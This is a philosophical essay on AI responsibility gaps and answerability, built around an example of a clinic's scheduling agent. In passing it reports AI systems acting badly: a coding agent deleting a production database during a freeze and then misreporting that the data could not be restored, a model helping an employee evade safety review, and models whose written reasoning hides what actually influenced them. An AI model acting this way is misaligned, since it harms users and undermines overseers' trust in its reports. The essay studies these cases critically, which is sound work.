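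The other three gaps differ from the culpability gap in a more basic way. A culpability gap means that no one meets the conditions for blame. But when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis that she cannot explain to her patient, someone owes an explanation and fails to give it. The same is true of the private contractors, also mentioned by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who could not or would not explain errors in the software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

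The doctor chose to rely on the system, or her hospital chose for her, and somebody can explain that choice. This is a reply to the possible objection that nobody can have a duty to give an explanation they cannot give.

Khomkhunsorn, who rejects the culpability gap, considers these other failures more urgent. People who work with a reliable system tend to trust it too much, stop checking it and stop thinking of its results as their own. Reliability therefore creates a risk, because a supervisor who has seen thousands of correct cancellations is less likely to notice the wrong one. But people can be responsible for a result even if they don't feel responsible. If the supervisor in version 2 says that the agent cancelled the appointment, the patient can still ask why nobody read the alert.

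### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that some gaps are unavoidable. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and they divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** anyone with a share made a causal difference to the outcome.
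- **Foreseeability Bound:** no one's share is larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The result concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. An AI agent's autonomy is defined here as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how much of its behaviour falls outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in that loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. The Foreseeability Bound then limits the sum of their shares to at most *n*(1 − *a*).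 Nobody outside the loop can have a share, because outsiders have no effect on those outcomes. If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the total is less than 1, which violates Completeness.

Suppose that the clinic's agent adapts to the supervisor's corrections, so that the two form a loop and the threshold is 1/2. If the agent's two scores are 0.8 and 0.75, its autonomy is 0.6. Each member of the loop can then have a share of at most 0.4, which leaves at least 0.2 of the responsibility with no one. If the agent did not react to the supervisor, there would be no loop and the theorem would not apply, however autonomous the agent was.

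Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 computer-generated groups and found unassigned responsibility only above the threshold. They acknowledge that this shows the model is consistent, but not that it describes real systems.

The theorem requires only causal responsibility, and none of its axioms refers to a person's values, so it is not about attributability in Watson's sense, despite the name of one axiom. The axioms don't describe answerability, because if the developer and the clinic both owe the patient an explanation, each owes a full one. Blame does not divide into shares either, since two people who together push a third off a bridge are not each half to blame. Shares that add up to 1 make most sense for dividing a sum of money, so the axioms come closest to legal liability for damages. Even there, as Tibebu and Shemtaga note, courts can hold several defendants jointly liable for a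 harm that cannot be divided. The model also allows AI agents to have shares, so the shares can add up to 1 without any human being responsible for much.

The Foreseeability Bound conflicts with Completeness even when no AI is involved. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, fires at a stranger and kills him. The probability of death was one in six, so the bound limits the man's share of responsibility to one sixth. Completeness requires someone to have the other five sixths, but nobody else did anything. Most people would say he is fully responsible and give up the bound.

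The proof also relies on the doubtful inference that someone who cannot predict what an agent will do cannot foresee the type of outcome. The clinic could not predict individual cancellations, but it could be almost certain that the agent would wrongly cancel somebody's appointment within a year. Few outcomes at the clinic depend only on the members of the loop, either. The developer decided how the agent would treat silence and the managers decided what it could do without asking, so both made a causal difference to the cancellation without being in the loop.

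## Answering for harm that was no one's fault

The developer and the clinic's managers both helped cause the follow-up to be cancelled, and each had a duty to guard against such mistakes. Kiener thinks these two facts are enough to make them answerable for the patient's four-month delay, even in version 1, where everyone took due care. He calls this strict moral answerability, taking "strict" from the law, where it means that nobody has to prove fault. If he is right, the clinic has to answer for the outcome as well as its own decisions, and Smith is wrong to limit answerability to what reflects a person's judgments.

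### The lorry driver

In the central example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, a sorrow that includes the wish that one's own actions had played no part in what happened. Many philosophers think the driver is not responsible. Kiener, in *Internal Research WiP*, summarises their reasons: the driver could not have foreseen the accident, could not have prevented it when it happened, and did nothing else wrong. Yet if he told the child's parents that the death had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled.

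*Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) presents the case as the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. One way to set out the conflict is this:

1. The driver is not at fault for the child's death.
2. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they are at fault for it.
3. The driver is morally responsible for the child's death.

Matthias would presumably give up the third claim, whereas Kiener gives up the second and replaces it with a sufficient condition for being answerable. A person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it (the causation clause) and had a prior duty to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause). The driver satisfies both clauses, because he hit the child and everyone who drives has a duty to prevent accidents. He is therefore answerable even though he fulfilled that duty completely.

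*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causing a harm as necessary for liability, and having a duty as necessary for both liability and moral accountability. But it adds that identifying who had the duty does not settle whether they are liable or morally accountable. Kiener can agree, since he is asking who owes an answer, not who should pay or be blamed. Like Kiener, Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that someone can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault. Kiener credits Duff with the idea that answerability can be strict.

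The driver should explain why he acted as he did, assure the family that he took care, and acknowledge his part in the death. If everyone knows that he was not at fault, a sentence or two may be enough. Kiener thinks the family is entitled to hear this from him even if they already know every fact, so an eyewitness could not answer in his place. Showing that he took care also protects the driver from blame, though it would not protect him from strict liability in law.

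### Gardner's next best thing

Kiener argues for this by extending an idea of Gardner's. When people fail to do what they had a reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or to make it up to them another way, or at least to apologise. This is so even if the parent was justified in staying at home. Kiener thinks anyone who sees themselves as a rational and moral agent has to accept this, because such a person cannot simply dismiss reasons that apply to them.

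The lorry driver seems different from the parent, since he did everything his duty required. Kiener replies that he fell short in another sense, because his precautions were meant to stop him hitting anyone and he hit someone. So it still makes sense to ask what the next best thing is for him. Kiener rules out dismissing the death as bad luck, because that would disrespect the victim's parents and so add a second harm to the first.

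Answering to the parents avoids this harm. By answering, the driver acknowledges that the accident connected him to a family who were strangers to him. The accident also harmed one side far more than the other, and a right to demand an answer puts the family in the stronger position in at least one respect. And by complying with their demand, the driver treats them as people who can make claims of their own. Kiener presents this as an inference to the best explanation rather than a proof. He argues that we should believe in strict answerability because it best explains what the driver ought to do after the accident.

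The weakest step is the inference from a duty that the driver fulfilled to a reason to do the next best thing. Gardner's principle concerns reasons that people did not conform to, and a driver who took every precaution conformed to his duty to take precautions. It would be simpler to say that he also had a reason not to hit the child, which no amount of care can satisfy, so Gardner's principle applies directly. But everyone has a reason not to injure other people, whatever they are doing, so the obligation clause would be unnecessary.

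Suppose a pedestrian slips on invisible ice and knocks a stranger over. Walking off without a word would be callous, even though pedestrians have little duty to guard against such accidents. Kiener can accept this example because his condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, it suggests that causing the harm explains more of the driver's situation than the driver's duty does.

### Carol and Dan

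After an accident with a self-driving car, there is usually no single driver to question. Kiener analyses three crashes involving Carol, an engineer who designs the car's software, and Dan, who uses the car. He intends both to be as blameless as the lorry driver.

In the double-causation case, an anomaly that Carol's careful tests did not reveal makes the car accelerate. Dan's settings, without his knowing it, would also have made it accelerate. Either alone is enough to cause the crash, as when two assassins hit the same victim at the same moment and each bullet is fatal. Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash. Following Zimmerman, he argues that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because "Dan did it too" is neither an excuse nor a justification.

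The backup case has a different result. A glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. Carol has designed a safety system that should take over if other systems fail, and if Dan's settings hadn't caused the acceleration, a fault in her system would have. Her system never came into play, so she did not cause the crash and only Dan has to answer for it. That seems right about the crash, but it would be odd if investigators lost interest in Carol, since her system was meant to prevent such accidents and would have caused this one. Kiener notes that someone in her position may still be responsible for other things, such as their own conduct.

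Joint causation is probably the most common pattern in AI. Carol's software speeds the car up whenever its sensors detect a clear road, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan has bought tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. (Dan looks a little careless here, since he did not worry about the tyres because he trusted the car to cope. The example would be a cleaner test of answerability without fault if the shop had sold him the wrong ones.)

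The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people are responsible only for the part or proportion of an outcome that they cause. Kiener objects that this confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. If two assassins each fire a bullet and it takes both bullets to kill someone, each assassin partly causes the whole death, because a death has no parts. Each must therefore answer for the whole death.

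He does accept that a person's responsibility may depend on how much they contributed. But how much they contributed depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each contribute less to the skid than to the double-causation crash, where what each did was enough on its own. If it means making a difference, they each contribute more to the skid, because it needed both of them, whereas the double-causation crash would have happened with only one of them.

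Kiener does not need to choose between these theories, because he treats answerability as all-or-nothing. A person either owes an answer or does not, however small their contribution was. People can differ in how strong their duty to answer is, and perhaps in whether the victims should approach them first. Similarly, a promise to water someone's plants and a promise to collect their child from school are equally promises, but breaking the second takes a much better reason.

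### Applying the condition to the clinic

Version 1 is a case of joint causation. The patient would have kept her appointment if the developer had made the agent consult a person whenever a patient did not reply, or if the clinic had not allowed the agent to cancel appointments. The clinic had a duty to guard against sick patients losing their appointments. On Kiener's view the developer had a similar duty, because a company that builds an agent to manage patients' appointments must guard against the agent harming them. So both have to answer for the delay.

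It is harder to say whether the supervisor is answerable. They had a duty to catch mistakes, but they contributed only by not catching one, and Kiener sets aside the question of when people are responsible for what they failed to do. The patient also causally contributed, by not replying. Under this condition, she would be answerable only if she had a duty to guard against delays in her own diagnosis, and even then it is unclear to whom she would be answerable.

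These verdicts, like verdicts about foresight, depend on how broadly we describe the harm. Kiener's duties concern broad types of harm, such as a medical system misdiagnosing patients, so it doesn't matter that the clinic could not have known how the agent would treat silence. Some foresight is still necessary, because people can hardly have a duty to guard against a type of harm they could not have anticipated. If one of the agent's reminders startled a patient on a ladder and the patient fell, the clinic would have helped cause the fall but would not have to answer for it under this condition.

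### An abundance of responsibility

Kiener expects many of the people behind a self-driving car to satisfy both clauses when it crashes, so he speaks of an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This abundance creates a dilemma, because it is not feasible to hold all of these people answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The charge of injustice seems overstated when people owe only an answer. An engineer could fairly complain if a court singled her out from fifty contributors to pay for the whole crash. The clinic seems to have less reason to complain if the patient questions it first, since it could answer for its own part and then refer her to the developer. A junior engineer named in a newspaper as the person to ask would have a better complaint than the clinic. Kiener himself gives a reason to start with some people, which is that their duty to answer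 is stronger. But he relies on theories of causation to measure that strength, and those theories disagree. In the clinic's case, it would be better to consider who knows most about the decision and who had taken on the patient's care.

The other half of the dilemma arises partly because he counts individuals. A developer can collect what its engineers and testers know and give the patient one reply. An engineer would still have her own duty to answer, but the patient would usually not need to call on her.

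### Does the condition reach too many people?

The manufacturer of the original lorry contributed to the accident, because there would have been no accident without the lorry. It also had a duty to guard against collisions by fitting good brakes and mirrors. It therefore seems to satisfy both clauses of Kiener's condition whenever one of its lorries hits someone, even if the lorry worked perfectly. Yet nobody expects the manufacturer to write to every bereaved family, and its silence is not callous as the driver's would be. Kiener defended his condition by arguing that refusing to answer would show disrespect, so his argument does not support the condition in cases where silence shows no disrespect.

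Kiener could reply that contributors owe an answer only when someone asks for one. If the parents write to ask why the mirrors left a blind spot, the manufacturer should not ignore the letter. That is plausible, but the manufacturer would be answering for its mirrors, and people who think that answers are owed only for conduct already accept that it should. Likewise, if the patient in version 1 asked, a tester at the developer should be willing to explain what the tests covered, but it would be strange for the tester to apologise for her lost months.

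The example also shows that the abundance of people involved has little to do with AI, since ordinary lorries also involve designers, inspectors and road planners.

Much depends on the obligation clause, which is supposed to limit how many people are answerable. Kiener openly assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI shares a general duty to guard against the activity's normal risks. He adds specific duties for each role, which are more plausible. Testers must include unusual scenarios, interface designers must make risks clear, and users must stay within the prescribed limits. But a duty to test thoroughly is different from a duty concerning every patient the product might harm. Someone who labels training data for an hourly wage may have no duty beyond labelling it accurately.

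If we drop the general duty and rely on the specific ones, far fewer people have to answer for the delay. The clinic still does, because it had taken on this patient's care, although Duff's point about prior responsibilities already implies that. The developer does too if companies owe a duty of care to the people their products act on. That duty is fairly easy to defend for a company that sells an appointment agent to clinics, but harder for one whose general-purpose language model the developer used as a component.

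### Responsibility for the harm, or a new duty after it?

Shoemaker thinks the lorry driver is not answerable for the child's death. As Kiener explains, Shoemaker regards an outcome as reflecting a person's judgment if the person still endorses their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to review and change how they make decisions to prevent similar incidents. The driver had no reason he could endorse for hitting pedestrians, and since he drove carefully, he has nothing to change.

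Unlike the driver, the clinic has an excellent reason to change how it decides what the agent may do alone after the cancellation. By the second half of Shoemaker's test, it might therefore be answerable for the delay even though the driver is not answerable for the death. Shoemaker could reply that the clinic is responding to new information, and that this does not show its original decision was poorly judged. The reply seems right if nobody could have had the information earlier. It also suggests a reason to distrust the clinic if it claims both that it could not have done better and that it changed its procedures because they were inadequate.

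Shoemaker's view allows that the driver has a new duty after the accident without being responsible for the death. People who accidentally step on a stranger's glasses should stop and help pick up the pieces, and we can explain this by saying that they are there and the stranger needs help. Perhaps the driver similarly owes the parents an explanation because they need one and he can easily give it. Kiener says that it doesn't matter for his purposes whether the duties after an accident are new or are old ones in another form. But it matters for the claim that the driver is responsible for the death, because a new duty to comfort someone can fall on people who had no part in what happened.

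Kiener's best evidence that more is involved is that no one else can fulfill the driver's duty for him. Even if a police officer told the parents what happened, perhaps more clearly and tactfully, they would still have something to demand of the driver. That would be puzzling if they only needed information. This evidence is not conclusive, because a new duty can also belong to one particular person, as the duty to thank someone does. But it shows that the duty depends on the driver having caused the death, not merely on his being able to help.

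In the clinic case, the difference is again whether the patient is owed an apology for the delay or only an expression of regret. On Kiener's view, the patient could reasonably object if the clinic's letter said only that an unfortunate event had occurred.

Another objection, which *Strict Moral Answerability* takes up, is that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms, because answering for something normally means giving one's reasons for it, and the driver had no reasons for hitting the child. Kiener allows that answering sometimes consists only in acknowledging one's responsibility or apologising. This makes the notion coherent, but it also brings him closer to his opponents. Smith could agree that the driver should acknowledge his part in the death and apologise, without calling this answering.

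Another of Kiener's replies would work even if strict answerability were not really a kind of moral responsibility. There is a gap only if there is a need for responsibility. Kiener argues that if people who cause harm reliably answered to those they had harmed, it is unclear what further need blame would meet. He still thinks blame is appropriate when someone's answer reveals a fault, but he wants defenders of the gap to say what is missing when it does not. That demand is reasonable, but they can still argue that victims have a claim to more than an answer, so the reply shifts the dispute to the need for responsibility without ending it.

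### Making oneself responsible

According to some philosophers, the lorry driver is not responsible straight after the accident but can become so by an act of will. David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) that people can take responsibility in this way for, for example, the actions of their child or country and the unforeseen consequences of their own actions. He also thinks they sometimes have a duty to do so. On this view, a driver who shrugs and drives on does wrong by refusing to take responsibility that he ought to have taken.

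This power extends only to what lies on the edge of a person's own agency, which Enoch calls its penumbra. Enoch cannot take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, for example, because it is too remote from him. A manager at the clinic, unlike one at a clinic in another country, could take responsibility for the cancellation.

It also matters what kind of responsibility a person accepts. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. They meant that the officer would be open to blame and punishment. The proposal would guarantee that there was always someone to blame, but blame implies fault. An officer who was careful does not come to be at fault by accepting responsibility in advance, any more than she would become hateful by declaring that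 people may hate her. If she was careless, she is to blame whether or not she accepted responsibility beforehand.

Someone can owe an explanation for a harm without being at fault. In earlier work, Kiener argued that suitably placed people can make themselves answerable for what an AI system did by declaring that they are, before or after the harm. He compared this to promising. A promise gives the other person a new claim, and a manager who tells a patient "I will answer for this" likewise gives her someone she can demand an explanation from. The scheme's weakness is that nobody has to volunteer, though an organisation could make it a condition of a job.

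Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Strict answerability lets Kiener avoid this objection, because on his newer view the manager was already answerable. By taking responsibility, she permits others to question her in particular, so they do not treat her unjustly by singling her out. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, compares this to a state waiving its immunity in international law. The waiver allows a court to hear a claim that already existed against the state. The manager's colleagues remain as answerable as before, so the patient may still question them if the manager's answers are poor.

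In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) doubts that an obligation to make amends always requires an act of will. People use "taking responsibility" for three things: accepting that one is at fault, assuming new obligations, and fulfilling obligations that one already has. In one of Goetze's examples, Alex's teenage daughter commits an armed robbery. Alex is not to blame, but he apologises to the victims and offers to help with their medical bills. Enoch would say that Alex first had to take on the obligation to make amends, whereas Goetze thinks he already had it as her father. To tell which description fits a case, Goetze suggests imagining that the person does nothing and asking whether they are failing to commit to putting things right or simply failing to put them right.

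The test favours Goetze's description of the clinic. If the clinic tells the patient only that the agent cancelled her appointment, she will complain that it has not explained itself or offered her an urgent appointment. She is unlikely to complain that it has not promised to do so. Enoch's description fits people less directly involved with the patient better. Suppose an engineer who designed the agent's reminders, and has since left the developer, hears of the case and offers to explain how they worked. She probably had no obligation to come forward, but having made the offer, she ought to keep it. Goetze thinks the two accounts suit different circumstances, depending on how closely a person's identity and agency are connected with the event. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies the idea to computing professionals, who must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they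 are not to blame for the harm.

Lang and colleagues make a related proposal for medicine, adapting what Danaher calls responsibilisation. Danaher applied it to tragic choices, in which every option has a moral cost and people should accept that the decision is theirs. Lang and colleagues extend it to choices that doctors have to make under uncertainty they cannot remove, even if the choices are not tragic in themselves. For example, a radiologist who defers to an opaque AI system would accept responsibility for the result without claiming that she could have known better. Unlike Kiener, they assume from the start that there is a responsibility gap to fill.

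If an arrangement relies on people volunteering to answer for harm, it matters who volunteers. Mason (2023) points out in *Pitfalls of Being in the World* that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort people's views of what they ought to be like, which affects how readily they take responsibility. At the clinic, a receptionist who has spent her career apologising for other people's decisions may well step forward before the executive who bought the agent. The patient would then be talking to someone who cannot explain why the clinic let software cancel follow-ups. If the clinic encourages the receptionist to step forward, it is using her sense of responsibility to spare the executive from having to answer.

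## Whether an AI agent can itself be responsible

An AI agent can apologise even more readily than the receptionist. If the patient asks the clinic's agent why it cancelled her follow-up, it will probably reply within seconds that it made a serious mistake and is sorry. If the agent were responsible, version 1 would contain no responsibility gap, even though every person in it is blameless. Tigard's later *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) draws on current theories of responsibility to argue that people might hold AI systems responsible. Shoemaker's three capacities make this more plausible, because an agent might have one of them and lack the others. For example, a system that weighed reasons well could be answerable even if it felt nothing for anyone.

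### Dispositions and character

In version 3, the agent treats silence as consent to cancel, and it would do so at every clinic that used it. People describe such stable dispositions as character traits, calling one model careful and another a flatterer, and these descriptions help anyone choosing a model. But Watson's attributability also requires ends that someone has adopted and is ready to defend. The clinic's agent tries to reduce missed appointments because the clinic told it to, and its habit of treating silence as consent is a by-product of training.

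Small changes in wording can also change what a model does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched many transcripts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one transcript, a model helped an employee secretly get round safety review and legal oversight because of an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a model invented a file name because its instructions allowed "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

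People's behavior also depends on circumstances, so these examples don't prove that a model can't have a character. But someone who would help with a cover-up whenever an employer asked for boldness has no real commitment against cover-ups, and attributability concerns an agent's commitments.

It is also unclear whether the character would belong to the model or to each agent that runs on it. One model may run at a thousand clinics, with different instructions and notes at each. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, focus on long-running agents that keep a memory rather than the underlying models. On that approach, the thousand clinics have a thousand agents, all with a habit that came from one developer. For now, calling such an agent careless seems closer to what Smart called grading. The criticism of values applies to the developer, which knew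 about the habit and released the agent anyway.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Answerability looks more promising, because many models work through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before they answer. If this text showed what produced the answer, an agent could tell the patient its reasons.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

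Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Across all models, it was 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent for hints presented as the model's own previous answer.

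These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but the models may not have become more likely to acknowledge hints. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher rate, 74.8 per cent, to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent.

The patient would normally see only the agent's final reply. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time and never in its answers. So a clinic that keeps the reasoning has better evidence than one that keeps only the messages sent to patients.

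Planted hints are artificial, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent probably doesn't need written reasoning to cancel an appointment. Even on harder tasks, the text can mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make an error in their written mathematics, correct it without writing the correction down, and still reach the right answer.

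Models also differ in whether they offer reasons. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source. Before a Claude model departed from the source, its reasoning usually included an argument that the source was misinformation, whereas GPT-4o most often departed from it without saying so. People can at least dispute Claude's reasoning, but it also looks responsible to a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction.

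Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by changing the supposed cause. In 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma misdescribed what a short piece of code does. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names were causing it. They then trained models to predict whether such edits would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved a lot, but only to about the level of a stronger model that had just read the transcript. In a further test, two small models learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no evidence that a model has special access to its own reasons, though larger models might differ.

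People misreport their reasons too. A supervisor may sincerely give the wrong reason for dismissing an alert, but on Smith's test they are still answerable if the dismissal reflected their judgment. Likewise, an agent's false report does not prove that it had no reasons, though it does make asking the agent a poor way to find out what they were.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his company's production database, which held its live records. It did this during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Afterwards it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and when prompted to score the disaster, it gave it 95 out of 100. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also quotes the agent as writing,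 "I violated your explicit trust and instructions". The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduces. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and was building a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

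The agent's confession is the more contrite of the two, but it explains very little. "Panicked" sounds like an excuse, yet nobody had any evidence that the agent had been in such a state. If it had blamed a particular instruction, an engineer could have removed the instruction and run the agent again. "Panicked" does not suggest anything to remove. The agent was also wrong about restoring the data, which is a reason to doubt the rest of its account. Nor did the apology commit anyone to doing anything differently. (Such apologies continue. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a different agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.)

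Masad's statement comes closer to an answer, because it concerns something people at Replit controlled. He acknowledged that releasing an agent that could reach live data fell below an acceptable standard, and he said what they were changing. But he did not explain why Replit had released the agent rather than separating the databases first. Lemkin was entitled to ask that, though a customer who has just read a heartfelt confession from the software may not think to. Replit would have to answer the question in the promised investigation.

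### Blaming and sanctioning an agent

Sparrow thought nobody could punish a machine, because it cannot suffer in the right way. Leibo and colleagues propose sanctions that do not depend on suffering. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can split up, so an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. If an agent pays for its own servers and has outlived its owner, a court could likewise seize its money or shut down its software.

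This could work well for an agent without an owner, but it is a form of liability, and people do not resent a ship they hold liable. Leibo and colleagues would not object to that, since they reject a sharp line between moral and legal persons and ask only which status is useful. But resenting an agent involves thinking that it showed too little concern, and the usefulness of having someone to resent does not make that thought true.

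The patient's resentment would therefore be fitting only if the agent could show, or fail to show, regard for her in Shoemaker's sense. A future agent might be able to do this by treating her perspective as a source of reasons, even if it felt nothing. But retraining an agent changes its later behavior without showing that it has understood what it did to her.

People sue a ship because its owner is hard to reach, but the clinic and the developer can both be found. If either could name the agent as the defendant in its place, sanctioning the agent would protect the people who made the decisions. Some laws already stop defendants from blaming the machine.

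### Instrument, fictional character or future candidate

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot respond to norms at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system responds to norms only if it treats some acts as forbidden, not merely as costly, and stops when it is about to commit one.
2. Training combines everything the system should value into a single number, the reward.
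3. The system's every step serves to maximise that reward, so it can treat an act as very costly but never as forbidden.
4. So it cannot respond to norms, and is an instrument, however sophisticated.

Step 3 is the weak step. Training adjusts a model to earn reward, but a trained model does not calculate rewards as it runs, and finding out what it has learned to do takes experiments. Natural selection also favours a single thing, reproductive success, yet it produced people who refuse to do certain things whatever they are offered. Sarma replies that people use optimisation without being wholly governed by it. That is true, but the argument also requires showing that the same could not be true of a trained model.

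If Sarma is right, people must treat an agent's statements as readings from an instrument and never as testimony. Sarma's example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. On this view, ChatGPT could not be answerable for that reply, so the lawyers had to answer to the court themselves. Sarma adds that professionals who check AI output under pressure to meet targets may merely tick off criteria. Putting a person in charge of the agent therefore does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgment.

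Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, agrees that AI agents are not really accountable, but he thinks it can be useful to say that they are "according to the fiction". On his account, developers create this fiction, and both developers and deployers should make clear to users that the agent is a made-up character. He hopes this will help close responsibility gaps. He imagines a psychiatrist and a patient who both defer to an AI agent, so the patient gets the wrong drug. If they had understood the agent as a fictional provider of care, he thinks, they would have been less inclined to treat it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the health system would have taken responsibility for its recommendations.

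In that example, real people close the gap. A story in which the agent is guilty cannot close it, because guilt in a story does not settle who is actually responsible. Developers would also have an interest in writing stories that blame the agent. Fisher insists that the fiction must not deceive, and he allows a fiction in which the agent is *not* responsible, which seems the better story for the clinic to tell its patients.

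Some future system might still qualify, since the evidence about present models does not show that software could never have commitments or weigh reasons. A good candidate for answerability would give reasons that predicted what it did when circumstances changed. Across conversations, it would also stand by those reasons or revise them when criticised. Even then, blaming it might be unfair. If a developer had trained it to have bad values, it would be in JoJo's position, with the developer in the role of his father.

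Even if an AI agent were responsible for a harm, that would not excuse the people around it. Similarly, a clinic that employs a competent receptionist still answers for how it trains and supervises her.

### When agents behave responsibly

Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that an AI agent that behaves like beings with moral status should be given that status too. Fisher takes this to imply that some agents could be accountable. He objects that behaviour is caused by mental states and so cannot be identical with them, and that virtue requires acting for the right reasons. The first objection is weaker against someone who treats behaviour only as evidence of a mind, since people have little other evidence of one another's minds. That person would still need to consider whether an agent's responsible-looking behaviour has a simpler explanation than a mind.

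*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

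With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gaps for two less capable models were about 1 and 5 points. An earlier paper, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also found that teams behaved less ethically than single models.

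Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they noticed. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, but shrank to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. They observed the behaviours without controlling them, so the result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

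In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, and this share was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so it would be hard to argue that being irresponsible in teams is part of its character.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

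Role responsibility, or at least the behaviour that goes with it, diffuses in these teams. Among people, this does not remove moral responsibility. A bystander who assumes that someone else has called an ambulance behaves less responsibly than she would alone, but others can still ask her why she did nothing. Conversely, an agent does not become answerable just because it checks more carefully after being named safety lead. A simpler explanation for the change is that it is following a different instruction.

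The same explanation applies to the teams' failures. As Srinivasan and colleagues note, staying within an assigned task can be a sensible way to follow instructions. If the clinic divided its appointment book among nine agents and told none of them to check whether sick patients were still being seen, the patient should ask whoever divided up the work for an explanation.

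## Whether anything is missing when no one can be blamed

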